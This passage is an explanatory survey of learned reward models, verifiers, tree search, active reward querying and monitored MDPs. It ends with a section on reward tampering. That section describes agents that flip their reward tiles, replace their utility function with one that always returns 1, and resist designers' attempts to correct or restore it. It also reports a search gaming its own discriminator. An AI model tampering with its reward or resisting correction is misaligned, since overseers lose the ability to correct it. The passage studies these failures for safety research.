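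For a reward model that prefers the right answer in 90 percent of pairs, n* is about 60 if the scores of wrong answers are spread twice as widely as those of right ones, and more than 40,000 if they are spread only 1.5 times as widely. These values approximate the crossover and don't give the exact best number of answers.

A reward model that scores the wrong answer above the right one in most pairwise comparisons can still succeed with a large n if the scores of right answers have the heavier upper tail. Even then, a learned model improves more slowly with n than an exact evaluator. The chance of failure falls exponentially with n under an exact evaluator, but only roughly as a power of n under a learned model with normally distributed scores.

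Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop. With no labels showing which answers are right, they fit two bell curves to the scores, assume that the curve with the higher mean describes the right answers, and estimate n* from both curves. The method would go wrong if the reward model scored wrong answers higher on average than right ones.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many systems use a *verifier* that only accepts or rejects, such as a set of tests for a computer program. It can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and these mistakes have very different effects. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that verifiers for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, the system needs twice as many attempts on average, but any answer it accepts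 is still right.

Accepting wrong answers is more serious. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}$$

where α is the chance that a single attempt is right, ϵ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ is the overall rate of acceptance. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are right, only 1 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If 1 attempt in 1,000 is right, 91 percent are wrong, and a system that keeps trying until something passes can't improve on that by making more attempts. In keeping with this, experts who checked accepted answers found more false ones among problems that had needed more attempts.

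*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reviews earlier work on coding problems. In that work, unit tests accepted some wrong solutions, which limited the accuracy of repeated attempts, and the best number of attempts was often small.

Without a verifier, a system can return its most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why the accuracy of this method stops improving with more samples, even though the chance of having produced a right answer keeps rising. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more samples make it more likely that the wrong answer will be the most common, and the search that produced the right answers is wasted.

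A greedy agent that corrects itself gets rid of its overestimates but keeps its underestimates, so underestimates do more harm. In a single large search, overestimates are more harmful, because the search can choose an overrated plan, while an overlooked plan usually has good alternatives.

### How accurate a tree search needs its scores to be

Best-of-n scores only finished answers. A tree search also scores unfinished ones to decide where to look next, so it depends on the scores at every step. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate these scores have to be. CodeLlama-13B, a language model from 2023, wrote database queries or short Python programs to solve mathematics problems, and a *discriminator* scored them.

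Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the scores. *Re-ranking* samples complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. *Iterative correction* has the model revise the best program for up to 10 rounds. Their *tree search* extends the most promising partial program by one line or one clause at a time. It scores each extension by having the model complete the program several times and taking the highest score.

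The first experiments used simulated discriminators that had access to the correct answer. Each returned the right score with a fixed probability and the reverse score otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as this probability rose. Tree search was the worst of the three methods when the probability was 80 percent or below, but it improved sharply at 90 percent and overtook the others. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the discriminator was perfect.

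Taking the highest score of several completions probably contributes to this sensitivity, because the optimizer's curse recurs at every step of the search. If all five completions of an extension are completely wrong programs, a discriminator that is right 80 percent of the time gives at least one of them a top score in 67 percent of cases. At 90 percent accuracy, this happens in 41 percent of cases.

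The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Spider and Bird are collections of database questions. For the learned discriminators, Chen and colleagues used language models whose input also included whether a program ran and what it returned.

| Task and discriminator | No search | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, learned (88.5% accurate) | 62.3 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
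| Spider, perfect | 62.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird, learned (85.1% accurate) | 16.0 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Bird, perfect | 16.0 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, learned (76.5% accurate) | 39.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, perfect | 39.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

With the learned discriminators, neither of the more elaborate methods was significantly better than re-ranking on any task. On GSM8K, tree search was tested on only 100 problems, and even the improvement with a perfect discriminator was not statistically significant.

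Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking, mainly because the language model had to generate so many completions. In one comparison on Bird, re-ranking took 17 seconds per question and tree search took 296.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 37 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and iterative correction didn't. In 8 of them, the search didn't explore enough to find the right query. In the other 29, the discriminator preferred a wrong query, and in 15 of those the system found the right query but later replaced it.

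Search can exploit a discriminator's errors without any deliberate attempt to deceive it. In one experiment, CodeLlama-13B revised its own mathematics programs and also served as the discriminator that scored them. It solved 10.2 percent of the problems, compared with 39.4 percent without any search. Its revisions added explanations in ordinary language, which raised the score because they shared words with the problem, but the programs no longer ran. Giving a score of 0 to programs that didn't run, and showing the discriminator the results of those that did, raised the share of problems solved to 42.2 percent.

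The 90 percent threshold is specific to this setup. The simulated discriminators made mistakes at random, but a learned one may make the same mistake about every similar program, which a search can exploit more easily. The language models are also old. GPT-4-Turbo already chose the right program in 93.8 percent of the mathematics pairs, but Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive for the full comparison and used GPT-3.5-Turbo.

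### When the search procedure is at fault

When more search makes results worse, the learned scores aren't always the only cause. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) used a search like AlphaZero's to guide Llama2-7B, another language model from 2023. A learned value model estimated from an unfinished solution whether the final answer would be right. They compared this search with their own version, ReSCALE, on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers.

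| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the large budget meant generating 16,000 to 18,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with 500 to 2,000 for the small one. The AlphaZero-style search therefore generated at least eight times as many tokens and was less accurate.

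Ugadiarov and colleagues found that when the search failed, it had kept returning to a few possible next steps and hardly examined the rest. It then favoured the step it had visited most often. A larger search budget made this imbalance worse.

ReSCALE divides the budget by a method called Sequential Halving. If there are 8 candidate steps and the budget is 24 simulations, it works as follows:

1. Each of the 8 candidates gets 1 simulation, and the worse half drops out.
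2. Each of the remaining 4 gets 2 simulations, and again the worse half drops out.
3. Each of the last 2 gets 4 simulations, and the better one wins.

No candidate can use up the budget before the others have been fairly tested. ReSCALE also adds random noise, called Gumbel noise, to determine which candidates enter the first round. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE solved 60.1 percent of the problems. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points without Sequential Halving and by 1.7 without the noise.

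Both searches used the same language model and value model, so allocating the budget better was enough to stop the decline. The value model may still have been inaccurate. A wrong estimate does more harm when a search commits early, because less of the budget is left for the alternatives. The differences are a few percentage points with one small language model, and ReSCALE was slightly worse at the small budget on both tasks.

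### Errors that do not change the choice

Many errors in a reward model don't change which plan the robot chooses. The robot predicted 9 for A instead of 10, but it would still have chosen A if C had not been an option. In general, if the predicted total for every plan is off by less than half the gap between the best plan and the next best, the robot still chooses the best plan. The gap between A and B is 4, so errors below 2 can't reverse their order.

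Much larger errors are harmless if they preserve the ranking. Adding 100 to every plan's score or multiplying all the scores by 3 doesn't change the ranking. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments and note that this has no effect on best-of-n. If each plan's outcome is certain, any other transformation of the total score that keeps higher totals higher is also harmless.

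The same transformation can change the ranking of plans if it applies to each step. Suppose one plan earns 3 and then 3, and another earns 5 and then 0. With no discounting, the first plan is better, 6 to 5. A model that predicts the square of each reward ranks the individual rewards correctly, but it scores the plans 18 and 25, so the planner picks the second plan.

A planner that compares scores with a fixed threshold can also go wrong even when the ranking is correct. Chen and colleagues ended iterative correction early if a program scored above 0.99. If a discriminator ranked all programs perfectly but never gave a score above 0.9, such a system would continue after finding the right program.

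Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Joar Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, the predicted and true rewards must rank all policies in the same order to guarantee that improving the predicted reward never reduces the true one. A planner with a limited budget needs only the correct order among the few plans that reach the top of its list, and these may be few enough to check with real calls to the evaluator.

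## Combining cheap predictions with a few real evaluations

A robot with a learned reward model can still use its evaluator. For example, an owner acting as the evaluator may have time to look through ten imagined rooms, but not a thousand. The robot can then score most plans with the learned model and ask the owner only about plans where an answer could change what it does.

### What one call is worth

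Suppose the robot knows that plan A gives a reward of 6, and that plan C gives either 12 or −5 with equal chance. C gives 3.5 on average, so without a call the robot carries out A and gets 6. If it first asks the owner about C, it carries out C when the answer is 12 and A when the answer is −5. Its expected reward is then (12 + 6)/2 = 9, which is 3 more than without the call. The robot should make the call if the penalty for calling is less than 3.

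In general, if y is the evaluator's answer and G(π) is the return of plan π,

$$\text{value of a call} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y]\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)]$$

This is never negative, because the robot can ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change the plan. If A gave 13 instead of 6, the robot would be just as unsure about C but would have no reason to ask.

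The call is worth the full 3 only if the answer is completely reliable. If the owner judges C correctly 80 percent of the time, the call is worth 1.3. At 60 percent it is worth nothing, because even after a favourable answer C is worth only 5.2 on average, and the robot still prefers A. But two independent answers of this quality are worth 0.2 together, because if both are favourable, C is worth 6.8 on average and the robot chooses it over A. A robot that values its calls one at a time would miss this gain because it would never make the first call.

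### Predicting for many plans and checking the best

The simplest mixed design uses the learned model as a filter:

1. The robot imagines 1,000 plans and scores them all with its reward model.
2. The evaluator scores the 10 plans with the highest predictions.
3. The robot carries out the plan that the evaluator scored highest.
4. It adds the 10 new scores to its training data.

Engineers call this surrogate-assisted optimisation and use it when each evaluation is a long simulation or a physical experiment. In the earlier example, where errors are normally distributed and as large as the differences in value, calling the evaluator on the top 10 plans raises the average result from 2.29 to about 3.0, close to the 3.24 from calling it on all 1,000. At a minute per room, evaluating 10 plans takes the owner 10 minutes, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 1,000.

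Ten checks may not be enough if 1 plan in 100 would earn −5 but the model predicts 12 for it. A search through 1,000 plans finds about 10 such plans, and in roughly half of searches they fill the top 10. If the model's other predictions are exact, the robot can instead evaluate plans in order down the list until a reward matches its prediction. This takes about 11 evaluator calls on average, and fewer if the robot retrains the model after the first few errors.

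*Bayesian optimisation* also takes into account how uncertain each prediction is. After a few initial calls, it repeats these steps:

1. Fit a model that gives every plan a predicted reward and a standard deviation.
2. Calculate for every plan how much a call is likely to improve on b, the best score so far.
3. Call the evaluator on the plan with the highest expected improvement, and refit the model.

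The expected improvement is

$$\text{EI}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ G(\pi) - b)\right]$$

For plan C, with b = 6, this is half of 6, or 3, as before. Now suppose the best score so far is 8 and prediction errors are normally distributed. A familiar plan with a prediction of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.20. An unfamiliar plan with a prediction of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.45, so the robot should ask about the unfamiliar plan even though its prediction is lower.

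*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a model to replace a reward function that is known but too slow to compute. The method selects new training examples to make the model more accurate on the states the agent visits as it explores.

### Calling where reward models disagree

A single neural network usually gives a prediction without a reliable measure of its uncertainty. A common remedy is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random parameters:

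1. Train each network on the same rewards.
2. Have every network score the imagined states.
3. Call the evaluator where the scores differ most.
4. Add the answers to the training data and retrain all the networks.

This can help when the owner's ratings don't show whether a clear floor or toys in their box earned the reward. Three networks might divide 10 points between the two, giving the clear floor weights of 2, 5 and 9. They all predict 10 when the floor is clear and the toys are in their box, but they predict 2, 5 and 9 when the floor is clear and the toys are in a cupboard. A single rating of the second room would show which weight is right.

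Disagreement among the networks doesn't always justify calling the reward evaluator. If their predictions for a plan range from −20 to −5, the robot won't carry out the plan whichever network is right.

### ReQueST: asking about imagined behaviour

In 2019, researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind combined these ideas in a system that learns what a person wants before it acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, called it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Earlier methods asked people to rate what an agent had actually done, so the agent had to drive into a ditch before anyone could tell it not to. ReQueST asks about imagined behaviour instead:

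1. It collects experience without a person present, for example by acting at random, and trains a model of the starting states and the dynamics.
2. It uses this model to construct hypothetical behaviours that should be informative.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
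5. Only then does a planner start to act, using the dynamics model and the learned rewards.

The predicted reward is the average of the three labels' fixed rewards, weighted by each label's probability. In one test, good steps earned 1, neutral ones 0 and unsafe ones −10. A step with an 80 percent chance of being good and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe therefore had a predicted reward of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the planner would choose to stand still instead.

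ReQueST constructs four kinds of behaviour for the person to label:

- **Behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees**, because the label is likely to change the predictions.
- **Behaviour with a high predicted reward**, to expose plans that the model overrates before a planner can exploit them.
- **Behaviour with a low predicted reward**, to add examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary experience.
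- **Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far**, because the ensemble's disagreement is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, especially early in training.

For each kind, a function J measures how well a behaviour τ serves the purpose. ReQueST looks for the behaviour that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the probability of the behaviour under the learned model. A small λ allows behaviour that could hardly occur but may be very informative. A large λ keeps the behaviour realistic.

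Reddy and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with a goal in the lower left of a square and a trap in the upper right. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, close to the goal, but in the test it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap. At first the reward model wrongly predicted high rewards far beyond the goal, because the good states in its few initial examples lay further up and to the right than the neutral ones. The high-reward queries revealed this mistake, and the person's labels corrected it. Later queries clustered inside the trap and around the edges of both regions.

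The final reward model detected every unsafe state. Charts in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) show a success rate that fluctuated between about 60 and 80 percent, and a crash rate that fell from about 90 percent to nearly zero. Two comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour that the agent had carried out during training. Their agents never reached the goal in the test and crashed about 75 percent of the time.

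The navigation task was designed to favour ReQueST, since the other methods could hardly encounter the trap during training. When the agent was tested from its original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes did worse. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand.

Car Racing, a video game seen from above, is a harder test because the system had to learn the dynamics from images. The agent earned reward for driving onto new stretches of road and lost reward for leaving it. Training and testing used the same starting conditions, but ReQueST still reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while both comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Their queries were less varied and seldom included driving off the road. Leaving out the low-reward queries reduced performance the most in this game, whereas only leaving out the disagreement queries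 mattered in the navigation task.

All these experiments used a program with access to the true reward in place of a person, so they did not test whether people could give useful answers about imagined scenes. Each result came from three training runs.

### A three-dimensional test with human raters

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the program with paid contractors. The agent saw a simulated arena from its own point of view and had to eat three apples, one of which was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

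Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to supply data for the dynamics model. Rating the imagined behaviour took only 10 hours. A contractor watched a short clip and drew a curve showing how the reward should rise and fall, instead of labelling steps. The first 500 curves were for random behaviour, and the next 200 for behaviour with very high or very low predicted rewards. The planner then compared 128 random imagined rollouts of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and planned again.

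This agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half its attempts. A model-free agent that received the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of them were contractors' mistakes during exploration. Removing these falls from the data made little difference to the finished agent's safety.

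With the three labels from the original method, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had hardly any examples of success. The curves were important because they also described how close the agent was to an apple, which gave the model something to learn from in most clips. Rahtz and colleagues still had to add a programmed bonus for eating, because the curves alone would have rewarded the agent for standing next to an apple forever.

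In another version, two blocks in the arena determined the reward the agent received, and touching them counted as unsafe. Only ReQueST learned the task. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples.

More ratings would probably not have helped much, since performance stopped improving after about 250 curves. The dynamics model kept improving with more data, but it needed far more human time, which could make the method impractical for a task such as flying a helicopter, which only a few experts can do safely. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers have no nearly unsafe states from which a robot could learn to keep away. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper.

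*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) used ReQueST as a baseline and gave it the exact dynamics from a physics simulator, so ReQueST did not need the part of its training data that is hardest to collect.

### Paying to see the reward

ReQueST can query the reward for states that the agent hasn't visited. In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent can query the reward only for the action it is taking, and each query incurs a penalty c. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) give the example of clinical trials, where measuring how a patient responded to a treatment may require an expensive test. The patient's health matters whether or not anyone measures it, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of all rewards, observed or not, minus the query penalties.

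In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly between the same few actions. Its best strategy is to call the reward evaluator for a while and then stop for good. If it skips a call, it learns nothing and has less time left to use the answer from a later one, so a call that wasn't worth making before can't become worth making later.

An ordinary agent loses very little by trying the slightly worse of two almost equally good actions, but an agent that loses c each time it observes a reward finds it harder to tell them apart. Its worst-case loss over n choices grows with n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constants, that is 464 instead of 100 for 10,000 choices.

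An agent that considers one call at a time will stop too early, like the robot with an owner who is right 60 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many looks in a row it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best. If this number is m, the agent pays only if

$$c\,m < \alpha \cdot (\text{expected loss from committing now})$$

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. In their tests the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked more reliably across different costs.

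When actions lead to new states, the agent also has to decide which rewards are worth observing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing that position's reward can't improve any decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small mazes. In one, all routes are the same until a late fork, and the agent should observe rewards only at the fork. In the other, the routes separate at the start, so every later reward affects which route is best.

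An agent that knows the dynamics can work this out before it observes any rewards. In a maze with a long unavoidable corridor, methods that estimated the value of each reward did better than others because they didn't observe rewards in the corridor. In a simple chain of states, they did worse because they observed rewards too often. Never observing rewards did remarkably well in the chain when the penalty for each observation was high. Krueger and colleagues don't regard these small experiments as a rigorous comparison.

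### When some rewards are never visible

Sometimes the agent can't get an evaluation, for example because the owner is away or a sensor covers only part of the house. Since 2024, researchers have studied such cases as *monitored Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment, specifies its states, actions, transitions and rewards. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, that determines when the agent can see its reward.

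In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch on a monitor. While the monitor is on, the agent observes its rewards but receives a penalty at every step. Once it has learned where the reward is, it should go there with the monitor off, because it still earns the reward without observing it.

Treating an unseen reward as zero leads to the wrong behaviour. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) shows this with a simulated robot that gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 0.2 when it uses a monitor to see that reward. If the robot counts unseen rewards as zero, watering seems to earn 0.8 with the monitor on and nothing with it off, so the robot never stops using the monitor. A robot with a learned reward model stopped using it once it could predict the rewards.

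In another test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water the plants in both halves. Then the researchers put cacti in the right half, where the robot lost a point for watering them. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two were distinguishable in its observations. It had never received a reward for a cactus, so its model predicted rewards for cacti from what it had learned about plants.

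If no call is possible, the robot can avoid plans whose rewards are uncertain:

1. Train an ensemble on the rewards that are visible.
2. Have several of the networks score each plan.
3. Average only the lowest k of those scores.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest result.

Suppose five networks all predict 9 for plan A, and predict 14, 13, 12, 12 and −1 for plan C. A robot that averages all five predictions gets 9 for A and 10 for C, so it chooses C. The cautious robot averages only the two lowest predictions, which gives 9 for A and 5.5 for C, so it chooses A.

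In a 2026 *Reinforcement Learning Journal* paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling applied a version of this method with 500 reward models. They let the robot see the penalty for watering cacti and added unfamiliar plants to the unmonitored half. The original robot watered one unfamiliar kind about 4 times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the monitored side. This rate varied greatly between runs, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0. The unfamiliar plant's numerical code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, so the model may have predicted an especially high reward for watering it. Cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered the ordinary plants 16 to 30 percent more often.

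Caution has a drawback while the robot is still learning, because it discourages the robot from finding out which rewards it could see. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In one kind, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward wherever it has never seen one, and maximises its return. In the other, it earns an artificial bonus for trying to see those rewards. The bonus depends on how likely the agent could still be to succeed. After n failed attempts, the upper limit on that probability is

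$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, the limit is 26 percent after 10 failures and 3 percent after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that it can't see.

The method did better than the previous best algorithm on 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how many steps it spends acting badly. This limit is inversely proportional to the lowest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If that probability is 5 percent, the limit is 20 times as high as if the agent always saw the reward. In one maze with this 5 percent chance, knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the steps needed by about 30 percent.

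### How a mixed design can miss the best plan

The most serious failure occurs when the learned model discards a good plan before the evaluator scores it. Suppose 1 plan in 20 puts the toys in a new basket. The owner would score these plans 20, but the model has no data on baskets and predicts 0. If the model's predictions for the other plans are exact and vary around 0 as before, none of the 10 plans that the robot checks out of 1,000 will use the basket. Every prediction it checks will be correct, so the model will seem perfect, and retraining it on the evaluator's scores will change nothing.

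The robot can guard against this by randomly choosing a few of the plans it checks. If it uses 2 of its 10 daily calls on random plans, it has about a 10 percent chance each day of checking a basket plan, so finding one will take about 10 days on average. The model can then learn to score the other basket plans correctly. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were this good, finding one with two random calls a day would take about 500 days on average, and the designer would need a better way to choose which plans to check.

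Calculating the value of a call doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation uses the robot's own beliefs. If the robot is 99 percent sure that C gives −5, a call seems to be worth only 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, even if the owner would have given C a 12. An ensemble can make the same mistake when all its networks generalise similarly from the same data.

A call may also produce a poor answer if the person can't understand the question. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that freely optimised behaviours became impossible to understand, and results were best when every imagined step had to follow the learned dynamics. In the navigation task, that restriction would have ruled out the useful questions, which were about places the agent couldn't reach in a single step from its starting point.

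When the reward is permanently hidden, no choice of evaluator calls can help. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never be able to see. A cautious agent takes the gold because that is the best choice if the worst possibility is true. It does so even if a more valuable treasure chest is on the left, and it will never find out what was there.

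## Using the evaluator or predicting its output: incentives to tamper with reward

A real evaluator is part of the world the agent acts in. The agent might gain access to the computer that runs an evaluator program, or it might flatter or deceive a human evaluator. If a plan can alter the evaluator, the agent has to choose between scoring the plan with the current evaluator and predicting what the altered one will return. The two scores can rank plans in opposite orders even if the agent calculates both perfectly.

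### One future with two scores

In Everitt and Hutter's grid, diamonds are initially worth +1 point and rocks −1, and the agent can flip the sign of either value by stepping on a tile. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks.

| Plan | Goal area afterwards | Reward the agent will receive per step | Score from the current evaluator per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
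| Bring in everything | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | −2 | −2 |
| Flip the rock tile, then bring in everything | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | 4 | −2 |

An agent that maximises predicted reward chooses the last plan. An agent that applies its current evaluator brings in only the diamond, because that evaluator scores a goal area full of rocks the same whether or not the agent has flipped the tile.

Tampering takes time, so a planner with a short horizon may choose the honest plan. Suppose the agent could have the diamond in place from step 10, or could flip the tile and have all four objects in place from step 30. Over 35 steps, the honest plan earns 26 and the tampering plan earns 24. Over 36 steps, the tampering plan earns more, 28 to 27, and over 100 steps it earns 284 to the honest plan's 91. A designer who tested the agent only on short tasks would see no sign of the problem.

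An agent with a learned reward model may not predict the 4 at first. Until someone flips the rock tile, its data fit the rule that a rock loses a point and the rule that a rock counts for whatever its tile shows equally well. Everitt and Hutter point out that if the agent accidentally walks over the tiles a couple of times, it may learn what they do and then prefer plans that use them. Unlike the tidying robot, which broke the vase because its reward model was wrong, this agent tampers because its reward model has become more accurate.

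Telling the agent the exact reward formula doesn't remove the incentive either. An agent that knows the formula and where the tiles are can work out the reward of 4 without any training. What matters is which parameters it puts into the formula. If Θ_t stands for the parameters now and Θ_k for the parameters at a later step k, the two scores are

$$\text{predicted reward} = \sum_{k=t+1}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t-1} R(s_k;\Theta_k), \qquad \text{current-evaluator score} = \sum_{k=t+1}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t-1} R(s_k;\Theta_t)$$

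The agent's next action can influence Θ_k, but Θ_t already has its value when the agent chooses.

A designer might prefer the agent to keep using its original parameters. The agent would have to store them, and something could alter the stored copy too. Everitt and Hutter therefore expect such an agent to behave much like one that uses its current evaluator, with the stored copy taking the place of that evaluator.

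The argument applies to agents that really do plan to maximise predicted reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

### From Gödel machines to use and mention

Everitt and Hutter think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2007) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its evaluator, a *utility function* that measures how good a course of events is. The program makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function. Before replacing that function with one that returns the maximum for everything, it would have to prove that the replacement leads to a better future as measured by the original one.

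Daniel Dewey made a similar distinction between two kinds of agent. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, contrasted reinforcement learners with *observation-utility* agents, which apply a utility function of their own to everything they might do and observe. Let h be a possible history of actions and observations, and P(h | a) its probability if the agent takes action a. The two agents score the action as

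$$\text{reinforcement learner: } \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_k r_k(h), \qquad \text{observation-utility agent: } \sum_h P(h\mid a)\,U(h)$$

The reinforcement learner predicts the rewards r_k it will receive in that history, while the observation-utility agent computes U(h) itself. If U counts the diamonds and rocks the agent sees in the goal area, a history in which the agent flips the rock tile and brings in everything still gets −2 per step.

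The formula doesn't protect the agent if the designer picks the wrong U. If the designer defined U as the sum of the rewards received, the agent would be a reinforcement learner again.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski likens the difference between the two designs to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is a city" uses the name of the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. A reinforcement learner maximises whatever the evaluator returns, which it can also do by changing the evaluator. An observation-utility agent judges possible futures with its current utility function, so changing that function later doesn't raise the score it gives them now.

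Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this idea into theorems. At each step, their agents choose an ordinary action and may also choose a new utility function for the next step. Three types of agent differ in how they score the results:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it assumes for later actions | Attitude to changing its utility function |
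|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either works | Wants to |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will then have | Avoids harmful changes |

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets rewards between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

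The hedonistic agent types the command because no chess strategy can score higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any plan can score. After typing the command, the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only goals are to survive and to keep anyone from restoring the old utility function.

The realistic agent doesn't type it, because it predicts that its future self would be satisfied with any move and would therefore lose more games, which is worse according to its current utility function.

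The ignorant agent assumes it will go on playing as before whether or not it types the command, so it sees no difference between the two and may ruin itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of an ignorant agent. The new theorem rules out harmful changes under all of a realistic agent's optimal policies, even if the agent breaks ties at random. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and covers only the situations the agent actually encounters.

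A realistic agent protects its utility function even when it shouldn't. If the designers made a mistake in the function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying apparently inferior actions lowers its expected utility.

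### Current-evaluator planning in two versions

An agent that always plans with its current evaluator can be *time-inconsistent*. Suppose it gets points for rocks and diamonds today, but only for diamonds from tomorrow on. Today it pushes rocks into the goal area, and tomorrow it pushes them back out to make room for diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter describe two ways for an agent to deal with this. A *TI-ignoring* (time-inconsistency-ignoring) agent plans as if all its later actions would serve its current evaluator. It plans with the evaluator in the usual way, but before each search it also reads the evaluator's current parameters P. It then scores every imagined state as R(s; P), even if the plan would have changed the parameters by then.

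A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that a changed evaluator will change its later actions. It works backwards from the end of the task:

```
CURRENT-EVALUATOR PLANNING, TI-CONSIDERING
1. Go to the last decision of the task.
2. List every state s and every setting P of the parameters
   that the agent could face at that point.
3. For each pair (s, P), imagine every action. Let the parameters
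   change as the dynamics model predicts. For later actions, use
   the choices already recorded for the changed parameters.
4. Score all the imagined states with P. Record the best action
   for (s, P).
5. Move one decision earlier and go back to line 2, until the
   present is reached.
6. Carry out the action recorded for the actual state and parameters.
```

This version takes more work. Two tiles with two settings each give four combinations, so the agent has to solve every state four times.

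The two agents behave differently if the rock tile lies on the shortest route. Suppose the agent has 20 steps and can deliver the diamond in 5 by walking over the tile or in 7 by going around it. The TI-ignoring agent expects to earn 16 points by the short route and 14 by the long one, so it walks over the tile. At its next decision, it reads the flipped parameter and starts to collect rocks. The finished goal area is worth −2 per step according to its original evaluator. The TI-considering agent predicts this and takes the longer route.

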